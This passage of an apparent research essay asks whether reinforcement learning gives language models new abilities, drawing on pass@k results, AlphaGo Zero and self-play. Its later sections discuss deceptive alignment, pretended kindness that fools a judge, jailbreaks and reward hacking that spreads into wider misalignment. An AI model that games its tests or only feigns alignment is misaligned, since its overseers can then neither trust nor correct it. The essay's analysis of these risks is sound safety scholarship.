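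Ordinary RLVR would struggle to get started on such puzzles because it learns only from successes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a success 0.8 per cent of the time. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, finding a success takes about 125,000 groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs new methods on such problems.

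Trainers can get round this by giving partial credit at first or by starting with easier problems. Practice on short puzzles might raise the success rate on medium ones from one in 10,000 to one in 20, and practice on medium ones might do the same for long ones. At every stage, RL only selects from what the model already produces. Dog breeders also choose only among the puppies they have, but over many generations their choices can produce a new breed, such as the dachshund. So even if RL works by selection, it may still produce new abilities.

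### Guesses, leaked answers and lost variety

Large values of k can make a base model look more capable than it is. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 23 per cent chance of guessing the right one in 256 attempts and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024. A base model also tends to try more different answers than its RL-trained version, which makes it more likely to guess correctly by chance.

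Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On the school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, after they set aside an unclear case, it had one for five of six, and the RL model had one for four of six. They also removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the base model still caught up with the RL model on the remaining 18. In programming, guessing is hardly possible because an answer has to pass a set of tests. Guessing therefore doesn't account for their main finding, though it may exaggerate it.

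Contamination is harder to rule out. If a problem and its solution were in the pretraining text, a base model might recall the solution once in 256 attempts, and that success would count as evidence that it could already solve the problem by reasoning. Zhang and colleagues removed copies of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their RL data, but they couldn't remove them from the text Alibaba had used to pretrain the model. Problems written after pretraining would make a better test.

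A low score at large k can also understate what RL has taught. In Zhang and colleagues' larger run, the base model and the RL model each solved about 61 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, while the mixture of the two solved 67.5 per cent. The RL model's choices were evidently useful on problems it didn't solve on its own, probably because its own answers were too similar. The mixture's lead over the RL model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model wasn't.

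### Byrnes's 99 per cent

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimates how much of a model's skill comes from pretraining. He writes that when a current language model does something impressive, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances, and he attributes the remaining 1 per cent to later training. He supports this with made-up figures for a model's chance of writing a correct proof of something difficult.

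One can convert them to bits by taking log₂(chance after / chance before), so that each bit doubles the chance.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Training on feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95 per cent. This is below 99 per cent, but Byrnes meant his figures only as a rough guide, and they support "almost all".

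However, the share in bits is a poor measure of importance because it depends on the length of the answer. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token a chance of roughly 10⁻⁵, so its chance of writing a particular ten-token string is about 10⁻⁵⁰. For a particular 1,000-token proof, the chance would be about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. If the chances after each training stage stayed the same, pretraining's share would rise to 99.95 per cent, even though RL would still raise the model's success rate from 1 in 100 attempts to 30 in 100.

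Pretraining and RLVR also depend on each other, like Lewontin's bricklayer and the man who mixes the mortar. RLVR needs a pretrained model because it would otherwise almost never find a correct proof to reward, and Byrnes's imaginary model would fail 99 times in 100 without RLVR.

His other argument is that RL changes the weights much less than pretraining does. This limits how much new information RL can store, but a small change may still have a large effect. Mehta and Chen left the original weights unchanged and trained only small LoRA additions, yet the model's success rate on a test of office tasks rose from 14.8 to 27.5 per cent.

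### Small improvements over long tasks

The difference between a small share and a small effect is largest in long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability q and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes with probability q¹⁰⁰:

0.90¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003 per cent

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

Suppose pretraining raised the chance of each correct step from 1 in 100,000 to 0.90, and RL then raised it to 0.99. Over the whole task, pretraining supplied about 1,646 bits and RL about 14, so pretraining's share is 99 per cent, as Byrnes says. But RL raised the model's chance of finishing the task from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3.

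The same example shows a problem with pass@k. Before RL, the model has less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing the task even once in 256 attempts, so by that test RL created the ability. But the model already succeeds at 90 per cent of single steps, so someone who looked at those would conclude that RL had only made it more reliable. Both conclusions are right, since the first is about the whole task and the second is about its steps.

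In real tasks, unlike in this calculation, a model can often notice a mistake and fix it. If it caught and fixed half of its errors, its effective success rate per step would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and its chance of finishing would rise from 0.003 to 0.6 per cent, about 220 times as high. This may be why writing "Wait" at the right moment matters so much. Steps also vary in difficulty, and a single step that the model can never do will stop it, however reliable it is on the others.

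### Models trained with far more reinforcement learning

Byrnes acknowledges in *Foom & Doom 2* that his rule might fail if developers scale up RLVR. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), he still holds that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. He cites Yue, Karan and Du, and Venhoff and their colleagues. A commenter objected that RL makes up a growing part of training, so papers from 2025 may soon be out of date.

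The objection seems fair to me. The training run in the table from Yue and colleagues lasted 450 steps, whereas DeepSeek's experiment with RL alone on a 32-billion-weight model lasted more than 10,000. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the base model. In their run, more training lowered pass@256, so longer training of the same kind may not be enough. They suggest better exploration and tasks in which a model acts, gets feedback and tries again.

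Work from 2026 doesn't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues still found that the base model matched the RL model at 256 attempts, but their models had only 4 and 8 billion weights. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, even when the researchers ignored the format of the answers. But the model could just have become more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. The same could be true of Mehta and Chen's gains on a much larger model, since a single-attempt score can't distinguish new abilities from greater reliability.

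The models that now prove theorems and work for hours without help have probably had far more RL than any of these, and outsiders can't test them the same way because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models. The companies could run the comparison themselves by saving versions of a model throughout a long RL run, giving each the same number of attempts at problems written after pretraining, and recording success on single steps as well as whole tasks. Later versions might solve whole tasks that the earliest one never finished. If the earliest version could already do every step, RL would have made the model more reliable. If it never took some of those steps in thousands of attempts, the elicitation view would be wrong about that model.

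## Removing the teacher through self-play and closed systems

RLVR starts from a model that has already learned from human text, so a sceptic can always attribute the model's later abilities to that text. A stricter test is to train a system with no one to copy and see whether it still develops the ability. The clearest result comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory by placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid.

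### Go without human games

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. One of its networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. Another had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself to predict which player would win.

The developers then trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or missing. The program has a single network, which started with random weights (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

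Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. N_total is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and c controls how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

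Suppose a position has only two possible moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 90 per cent and B 10 per cent, but the positions after A have an average value of 0.1 and those after B an average of 0.4. With c = 1, the search will try A about 120 times and B about 1,480 times, reversing the network's initial ranking.

When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

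(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights. The result z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and πₐ is the share of tries that the search gave to move a. In the example, training moves the network's probability for B from 10 per cent towards 93. The next search then begins with a better guess and spends more of its simulations on good moves.

The term with πₐ trains the network to imitate the search. So AlphaGo Zero does have a teacher, but the program builds it from the network itself, the rules and extra computation. The search is nearly useless as a teacher at first, because a random network guides it. But even games between random players have a real winner, and training on those results gradually makes the network's values useful for guiding the search.

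AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself, and then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In a second run, a larger network trained for 40 days and then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. The table shows ratings from the developers' own tournament. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

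| Player | Learned from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130 points and drops below the 2015 version. Engineers wrote the search procedure, so much of the finished player's strength depends on something built in, although the search is useful only when guided by the network.

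Master used the same learning algorithm, but it used both human games and input features that people had designed, so the match against it does not measure how much harm human games alone do.

### Better at predicting people and worse at playing

For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict moves in a large collection of human games. On professional games that neither network had trained on, the human-trained network's top-ranked move matched the professional's 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero. Yet AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

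A network trained to predict human moves can therefore imitate people better than a self-play network does and still play worse. Its training rewards it for predicting a common mistake as much as for predicting a brilliant move. In self-play, common mistakes lose games, so the network learns to avoid them.

AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as a professional 49 per cent of the time, although it had never seen a human game. It also found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later preferred variations that no one had known. The program and people presumably agreed so often because the rules of Go make some moves better than others. Human-like behaviour is therefore weak evidence of copying when the task itself favours that behaviour.

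The order in which a system learns may help show whether it learned from humans. Human beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training, after it had picked up much subtler ideas. A system taught by humans would probably not have learned in this order.

AlphaGo Zero's designers still gave it the rules, a precise scoring method and a network suited to the board's grid. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, and they tuned the search settings using a preliminary run. Beyond that starting point, the program developed its skill through self-play, and it became better than anyone who could have taught it.

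### Gaining knowledge without gaining information

This can look like something for nothing, because the program received no data from outside during those three days. In the theory that Claude Shannon founded, the information in a message is the uncertainty that it removes, and no computation can increase it. If W is something in the world and X is what a system has received, then whatever the system computes from X satisfies

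I(W; f(X)) ≤ I(W; X)

where I(W; X) is the amount of information X gives about W. Random choices inside the system don't help, since they have nothing to do with W.

Go is consistent with this principle. Its rules fit on a page, and they already determine which moves win from every position. Someone who knew the rules and had unlimited time to think would learn nothing from AlphaGo Zero's games. A short program could in principle play perfectly by trying every continuation, but no computer could finish running it. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷², although not all of them are legal.

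Shannon's measure doesn't count the computation needed to work out what known facts imply. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but a person who knows only the number still has to compute them before using them. Self-play did this kind of computation for Go on a huge scale. It turned consequences of the rules, which no one could have worked out in time, into weights that a computer can apply in less than a second.

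Chollet's formula for intelligence has a related gap, at least as it stands. It measures a solution by the length of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run. The rules of Go plus an instruction to try every possible game make a very short program that solves Go. By that measure, AlphaGo Zero held almost the whole solution before it had played a game, so it gets a low score for its three days of learning.

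A closed system can learn only what follows from its starting information. Given only the axioms of arithmetic, it could prove theorems indefinitely, but it could not work out the population of Lagos.

### Why language is harder than Go

Vocabulary is one reason no one can simply repeat AlphaGo Zero with English. Two networks that started with random weights and talked only to each other might develop a useful code, but nothing would push them towards English, because English words are conventions and don't follow from any rules we could give the networks.

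Another reason is that every game of Go ends with a result. In self-play, both sides are about equally strong, so each wins about half the time, and the system has both wins and losses to learn from at every level of skill. A language model with random weights would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

Most subjects also lack a reliable automatic way to check results. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay from January 2025, Byrnes points out that a chess simulator can judge perfectly who has won, and that the proof checker Lean can do the same for whether a formal proof is valid. Systems such as AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover use such checkers to improve at finding proofs. No comparable program can judge an argument in moral philosophy, a military strategy or a business plan.

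### A model that sets its own exercises

A computer can check answers to programming tasks by running the code. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Absolute Zero* to train a language model on tasks it made up itself. The model alternates between two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs them to find the output. As the solver, it sees some of these three pieces and has to work out the rest.

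For example, a program that squares a number and adds 3 outputs 19 when the input is 4. The solver might have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces 19, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Zhao and colleagues call these deduction, abduction and induction.

The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

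reward = 1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 if r = 0 or r = 1

The proposer's reward is 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver rarely gets right, such as one it solves once in eight attempts. As the solver improves, old tasks bring less reward and the proposer has to find harder ones, much as a Go program trained through self-play faces an opponent that improves along with it.

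Training on these self-made coding tasks raised the average mathematics score of one 7-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points and that of a code-specialised version by 15.2 points. On a combined average for mathematics and code, the method scored 1.8 points higher than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems.

But the "zero" in the name refers to data added after pretraining. Both models had already learned to write Python from human text, and the gains seem to depend on this. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively, so the more capable starting models gained more. The version specialised in code began 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues also report that the model began to write step-by-step plans as comments in its code without being asked. Human programmers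 often do this, so the habit may well have come from pretraining.

*Absolute Zero* therefore removes the person who sets the exercises, but its model still first learned from code that people wrote. Its average scores also don't show whether the model solved problems that had been beyond it or only became more reliable, a question that is disputed for RLVR in general. Training from random weights would be much closer to AlphaGo Zero. It would probably need a tiny programming language in which random strings are often valid programs, so that the model could earn its first rewards by chance.

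### Training on unchecked output

Models can also train on their own text with no external check. Each new model then learns from a limited sample of what the last one wrote. Anything rare may be missing from that sample by chance, and later models cannot recover it. Researchers call this gradual loss model collapse.

A simple calculation shows how it happens. Suppose each model writes 100 texts and the next model copies their mixture of topics exactly. If one text in 100 is about beekeeping, the chance that the next sample contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Let D be the probability that two randomly chosen texts are about different topics. With n texts in each sample, the expected value of D after t rounds is

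D_t = D₀ · (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, the models keep 37 per cent of the original variety after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. Real models would lose more if they also copied imperfectly or generated text at a low temperature.

One remedy is to keep the old texts, including the original human ones, and add each new batch to the pile. The k-th batch then makes up only 1/k of the total, so its chance errors matter less and less. The expected variety after t new batches is

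D_t = D₀ · (1 − 1/(2²n)) · (1 − 1/(3²n)) · … · (1 − 1/((t + 1)²n))

For n = 100, this never falls below about 99.4 per cent of the original value, no matter how many rounds follow. Adding new human text or new observations also helps, because it can bring back what has disappeared.

These remedies preserve what the models already had, but they don't make the models any better. To improve, a model needs something that favours good outputs over bad ones. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and kept improving because search and the results of finished games selected the better moves. Its designers also kept its play varied by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25 per cent, into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search, so that the program might try any legal move. Language models also need a way to preserve variety, because RL tends to make their answers more alike.

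### Millions of models in a sealed box

Byrnes proposes a much larger version of the test in the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. It would seal millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, leave them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and then check whether they had developed new science and technology. Humanity has done something similar. According to Byrnes, people invented writing, mathematics and industry with the same brain design they had 30,000 years ago and without training data from outside. He thinks language models as we know them could not do the equivalent.

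The virtual world makes the comparison with people fairer, because people learned a great deal from nature by planting seeds and watching the sky. The models could likewise run experiments to discover the laws its programmers had written, while still receiving no new human ideas.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says that open-ended progress needs a source of new ideas, a way to select the better ones, and a way to accumulate those so that later ideas can build on them. Evolution does this with mutation, natural selection and inheritance. Scientists propose hypotheses, select among them through criticism and experiment, and collect the results in textbooks, which leave out what turned out to be wrong.

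Byrnes grants that models can generate ideas, but he has doubts about selection and accumulation. A simple calculation shows why selection matters so much. Suppose the models propose 100 ideas, of which 20 are sound, and they accept 90 per cent of the sound ideas and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. They keep 18 sound ideas and 8 unsound ones, so 69 per cent of what they keep is sound. If each later idea rests on three of these, chosen at random, the chance that all three are sound is only 33 per cent. If the models accepted 1 per cent of the unsound ideas, that chance would be 88 per cent. Byrnes makes this point without numbers when he says that errors would compound if the models kept whatever seemed right.

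He distinguishes selection by new evidence from selection by "discernment", a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Natural selection uses only evidence. His example of discernment is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics without having used a proof checker. He also says discernment can improve with practice, even without outside confirmation.

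Mathematics is a favourable example, though, because a careful reader can check each step of a written proof. Byrnes considers the objection that subjects without experiments or proofs, such as moral philosophy, have made hardly any progress, and replies that it is partly true but overstated. The mathematicians also started with years of schooling, so they resemble a pretrained model more than a randomly initialised one.

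The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that language models already pass on ideas as richly as people do, so we should not expect AI to repeat the sudden jump in ability that culture gave humans. Byrnes objects that this overlooks selection and accumulation. His objection seems only half fair. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which sets out Pope's view, treats accumulation as the turning point in human history, arguing that better brains made little difference until culture let learning build up across generations. Byrnes's point about selection is stronger, because a culture that passes on every idea equally well also passes on its mistakes.

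### Would a perfect imitator pass?

A commenter replied to Byrnes that the box test can't show that imitation itself has a limit. People invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people would invent it too. If language models failed in the box, that would show only that they imitate people badly.

Byrnes answered that his claim is narrower. He accepts that models capture deep knowledge but doubts that they can copy the process of learning, as in his AlphaZero example. If 1,000 people kept diaries while learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, a model trained on the diaries would learn the subject and all the usual misunderstandings. But Byrnes doesn't think it would learn how to make sense of a subject that no one has invented yet.

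This largely concedes the commenter's point about a perfect imitator, but it leaves open how a real one inside the box would store what it learned. The commenter suggested notes, and wondered whether intelligent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent almost anything if they wrote everything down. Byrnes thinks they could not. He imagines people from a century before linear algebra who each get one hour to work on it and then pass notes to the next person. He argues that its concepts depend on one another so heavily that no one could absorb the earlier notes and add to them in an hour.

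The example is persuasive about people, but a model can read in a minute what would take a person all day. The model would still need to reason well with concepts it had seen only in notes, and Byrnes expects it to struggle with a large body of unfamiliar, connected ideas. If he is right, the models' weights would have to keep changing. If a model were pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human text and then learned from a trillion tokens of its own work every year, human text would make up about 3 per cent of its training data after 1,000 years.

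Byrnes concludes that the rule for choosing this new material would come to shape the models almost completely, and that it would have to choose material by its consequences. He considers such learners dangerous, which is a separate matter from whether they would work. Another commenter pointed out that people also learn from observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. In the virtual world, failed predictions could correct many beliefs this way, but they would help less in deciding which questions to ask or which concepts are worth having.

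### A version that someone could run

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. That is no longer true, since GPT-5.4 Pro has proved Erdős's conjecture about primitive sets. The proof met only part of his standard, however, because people, rather than the model, saw that the method was useful elsewhere and built on it. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fully test that standard either, because its short games don't require a model to build a growing body of knowledge.

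A small sealed test could check all three requirements without thousands of simulated years. Researchers would write a program that generates artificial worlds, each with its own objects and laws. In each world, solving the earlier problems would make it possible to find the ideas needed for the later ones, as division builds on multiplication. A group of models would get the basic laws and a simulator for experiments, with no human input after that. The researchers would withhold a set of test problems, sorted by level, during the run.

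Running the same world under different conditions would show what caused any improvement. Some groups could keep notes, and others could also train on the material they chose to keep. A control group would keep nothing but get the same total number of attempts, because more attempts let a model solve more problems even if it learns nothing. This table gives invented figures for the percentage of test problems each group solves.

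| Condition | At the start | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, same number of attempts | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Notes only | 10 | 35 | 37 |
| Notes and weight updates | 10 | 36 | 68 |

Results like these would support Byrnes's claim that notes soon reach a limit but count against his claim that language models can't accumulate knowledge at all. If the group with weight updates also stopped near 37 per cent, his view would look much stronger.

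Besides recording the final score, researchers could sample the claims that each group kept and check how many were true in its world, which would show whether errors were compounding. They could also compare new copies of the model with and without a group's notes, to see whether the notes contained real knowledge or just a record of activity.

One more condition would test discernment. The models could still observe their simulated world, but they would get no feedback on whether their general claims were correct, and the researchers would use the answers only for scoring. Models that improved under this condition would be doing what Byrnes thinks mathematicians can do and language models can't. If they improved only when a checker gave them feedback, they would resemble AlphaGo Zero, which depends on the rules of Go to determine the winner.

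The worlds would have to be unfamiliar, or the models might recognise ordinary physics under new names. Even then, models pretrained on human text would already have learned human habits of investigation, so success would show only that they could go on learning without people. To test whether a network could also learn how to investigate without people, researchers would have to start it from random weights in a world simple enough for it to make its first discoveries by chance.

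## What the origin of an ability implies for safety

Byrnes thinks that any AI able to pass his sealed-box test would be dangerous, because of where its abilities would have to come from. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* presents his reasoning as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, who points out that most people and most language models aren't ruthless. The argument has five premises:

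1. An AI that invents new sciences or runs companies for years can't be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice, there are only two explanations. The AI may have learned to do what skilled people do (imitation), or it may search for actions that bring about results it wants (consequentialism).
3. Imitating people brings human habits and motives along with human skills.
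4. Consequentialism is ruthless by default, meaning that the AI will lie, cheat and harm people whenever that serves its goals.
5. Superintelligence has to draw on consequentialism, because imitation can't go far enough beyond human data.

Byrnes concludes that superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone first invents a way to prevent that. He thinks a solution probably exists, because evolution gave people social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to give an AI the equivalent. He expects superintelligence to come from a new, more brain-like design, though his conclusion doesn't depend on this. He argues that developers will have to add consequentialism to language models to push them far beyond human data.

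The premise about random action is hard to dispute, and the sealed-box test already provides much of the support for the premise about superintelligence. The other three premises are more open to question.

### Sources other than imitation and search

A commenter asked why there should be only two explanations. Byrnes replied that if any other approach might plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. He made an exception for conventional programming, which can do impressive things but in his view won't lead to superintelligence.

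Learning by prediction also seems to be a source of ability, as when a network learns from weather records. Byrnes argues that prediction teaches a system what is true but not what to do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines seeing a man queue for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that people who stand in this queue get ice cream, but will join it only if they already want some. This is a good point, but it narrows the premise. Imitation and consequentialism may be the only two ways to choose actions, but they aren't the only two sources of ability. Most of a planner's skill could lie in its predictions, with a very simple search using them to choose actions.

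The commenter who asked about the two explanations also suggested three more routes. A model could think for a long time and then train on the best of what it wrote, ordinary software could coordinate many calls to a model, or developers could try many training methods and keep those that don't produce ruthless systems. Byrnes expects the first two to fail his sealed-box test, and the third seems to him to restate the problem. But doubting that these methods would lead to superintelligence doesn't show that they would be unsafe, and Byrnes allows that it might be good news if long thinking were enough.

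The premise also doesn't establish what kind of system each source of ability produces. Training can select behaviour by its consequences without producing a system that weighs consequences when it acts. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained through self-play to win, but without search it picks a move after evaluating the board once. RLVR could likewise give a language model good reasoning habits but no goal beyond the current problem. Byrnes's claim about ruthlessness applies to systems that search for ways to get what they want, and the training method alone doesn't show whether a model does this.

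### Whether imitators pick up human motives

Pretraining turns what a model reads directly into what it writes, and Byrnes points out that people don't learn this way. Someone who sees another person skateboarding may take it up if they admire that person and avoid it if they despise them. Byrnes argues that because a language model gets its behaviour so directly from humans, it tends to get the desires and habits behind that behaviour too. Most kind people aren't hiding a plot, so a model that writes kindly is unlikely to be hiding one.

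Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into sincere kindness, kindness that turns to betrayal when the opportunity arises, and everything else, such as incoherence and bad temper. Human feedback removes most of the third group, but raters can't tell the two sorts of kindness apart, so the ratio between them stays the same. RLVR then rewards success by any means, which he expects to favour treachery.

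Some invented figures show what this depends on. Suppose sincere behaviour starts out 20 times as common as treacherous behaviour, and each round of training multiplies the amount of each by its success rate. If treachery succeeds 10 per cent more often, the ratio after n rounds is

20 / 1.1ⁿ

and treachery becomes the more common after 32 rounds. If it succeeds no more often, the ratio stays at 20. So RLVR makes a model ruthless only if ruthlessness pays in the training tasks. Byrnes accepts that fixing faulty tasks would help, but he doesn't know whether it could remove the effect entirely.

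Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and few people with that control would accept humanity's extinction. An AI that took control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person, and imitation training is designed to remove such differences.

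Cohen and Hutter spend much of their paper answering arguments that a planner hidden inside the imitator could take over. Yudkowsky, for example, reasons that a network able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only computes a plan. To predict how a manager would get some computers built, the network might work out which emails the manager would send, but it wouldn't send them by doing so. The routine would be dangerous if its task were to choose what to write in its own computer's memory to change the world, but predicting people doesn't give it that task.

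Another worry is deceptive alignment, in which the hidden planner imitates people well during training so that its weights won't change, then pursues its own goals after release. Cohen and Hutter object that the planner's only useful function during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A fixed "yes" would do this just as well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They are less confident about this reply because it depends on the network's architecture.

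These replies are fairly persuasive about hidden planners, but the simple argument that no single person has taken over the world doesn't account for copying. A system that imitates people could run as a million copies working day and night, which no person can do. Even if each copy acted just as a person would in its position, together they might gain power that no person has had. The argument also covers only systems that imitate people. Cohen and Hutter consider RL agents that plan over the long term far more dangerous and want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. Current language models are trained with both imitation and RL, so it isn't obvious which treatment they should get.

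Yudkowsky's view that GPTs are predictors also implies that a network could predict people without having a mind like theirs, as an actress can play someone whose motives she doesn't share. If so, human-like behaviour in ordinary situations doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour in strange ones. Byrnes thinks this view is too pessimistic but accepts that models don't always generalise as people do. His examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about how closely an imitator's actions match a person's, so it is weakest in situations unlike any in the training data.

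### Whether consequentialists have to be ruthless

Programs that learn from reward often exploit loopholes. Byrnes mentions one that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. He expects a capable system to treat human rules the same way, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

People are an obvious counterexample, since they plan and pursue goals but mostly aren't ruthless. A commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought that selection could make AI less ruthless, as it does people. Someone who exploited friends whenever they could get away with it would end up with few close ones, and developers can watch an AI far more closely than people can watch each other. Byrnes answered that if kindness is the best way to get something, a ruthless agent can notice this and act kindly too, which he calls "strategy-stealing". In his view,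 training by results is at best neutral between real and pretended kindness, and more likely favours pretence.

This shows that a ruthless agent could do as well as a kind one if it could pretend to be kind without any disadvantage or chance of detection, but not that training would produce such an agent. If training is neutral between the two, the result depends on the starting point, and a pretrained language model starts with mostly human behaviour. Byrnes's conclusion is therefore much better supported for a system that starts from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, than for one pretrained on human text.

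Several commenters suggested that RL could turn a pretrained model into a consequentialist with human-like goals. One thought sustained character training was more than 50 per cent likely to produce capable AI that wasn't ruthless. Byrnes replied that if the AI kept learning for centuries, new material would swamp what it had learned from people. The commenter then proposed making character training a fixed share of every new batch, such as 5 per cent, so that its share wouldn't shrink however long the AI kept learning.

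Byrnes doubts that this would keep working. He argues that training a model to call itself honest makes it act honestly only because, in human text, people who promise to be honest usually are. If they always lied, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason we have to expect the word "honest" to have its usual effect. A separate judge with fixed weights would keep the old meaning, but a more capable model might learn to fool it. This is a serious objection to leaving an AI to learn alone for centuries, but a weaker one if people keep retraining the model on new human text.

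### Larsen's hypothesis and its rivals

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen proposed that a model's alignment depends mostly on whichever parts of training contributed most to its capabilities. Alignment means how well a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Larsen compared training to bringing up a child. Making a child write "I won't do X" a hundred times or take a single ethics class rarely changes how the child behaves, but years of the same moral teaching at home, school and church often do. He thinks current alignment training is closest to the ethics class, because most training consists of predicting text or solving problems in mathematics and code.

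His reason is that a model's habits on long tasks probably come from the training that taught it to do long tasks. Unlike Byrnes's, this argument doesn't require that abilities have only two sources or that consequentialism is ruthless.

Some readers thought a stage of training matters most when it resembles the situations in which people will use the model. Larsen's comparison fits this explanation equally well, because a religious upbringing resembles a child's later life more than writing lines does. But it is unclear which stage most resembles the situations that worry people, such as an AI managing a huge number of its own copies. RLVR tasks and the alignment training exercises that tempt a model to misbehave are both much smaller in scale.

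Another reader thought that skills and motives might be separable. A model could learn useful habits through RL and still use them only to serve motives it learned elsewhere, especially if developers trained those motives carefully before and after RL. The same reader pointed out that even a perfect reward for coding would do little to train a model to leave people in control, because ordinary coding exercises don't involve that choice.

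Pretraining may also account for most of a model's ability. RLVR can't teach a model anything until the model gets at least one answer right, so one reader attributed most of the model's ability to pretraining and wanted alignment training to begin at that stage. This reader accepted Larsen's rule but disagreed about which stage it picks out. Byrnes's 99 per cent estimate would support the same choice, but such estimates depend heavily on how one measures each stage's share. Larsen's rule can't yield firm predictions until "contributed most" is defined.

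### Misalignment that spread from cheating

Reward hacking means getting a reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that exits before its tests can run. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 study of its effects by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The team told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through artificial documents, then trained it with RL on coding tasks where cheating worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

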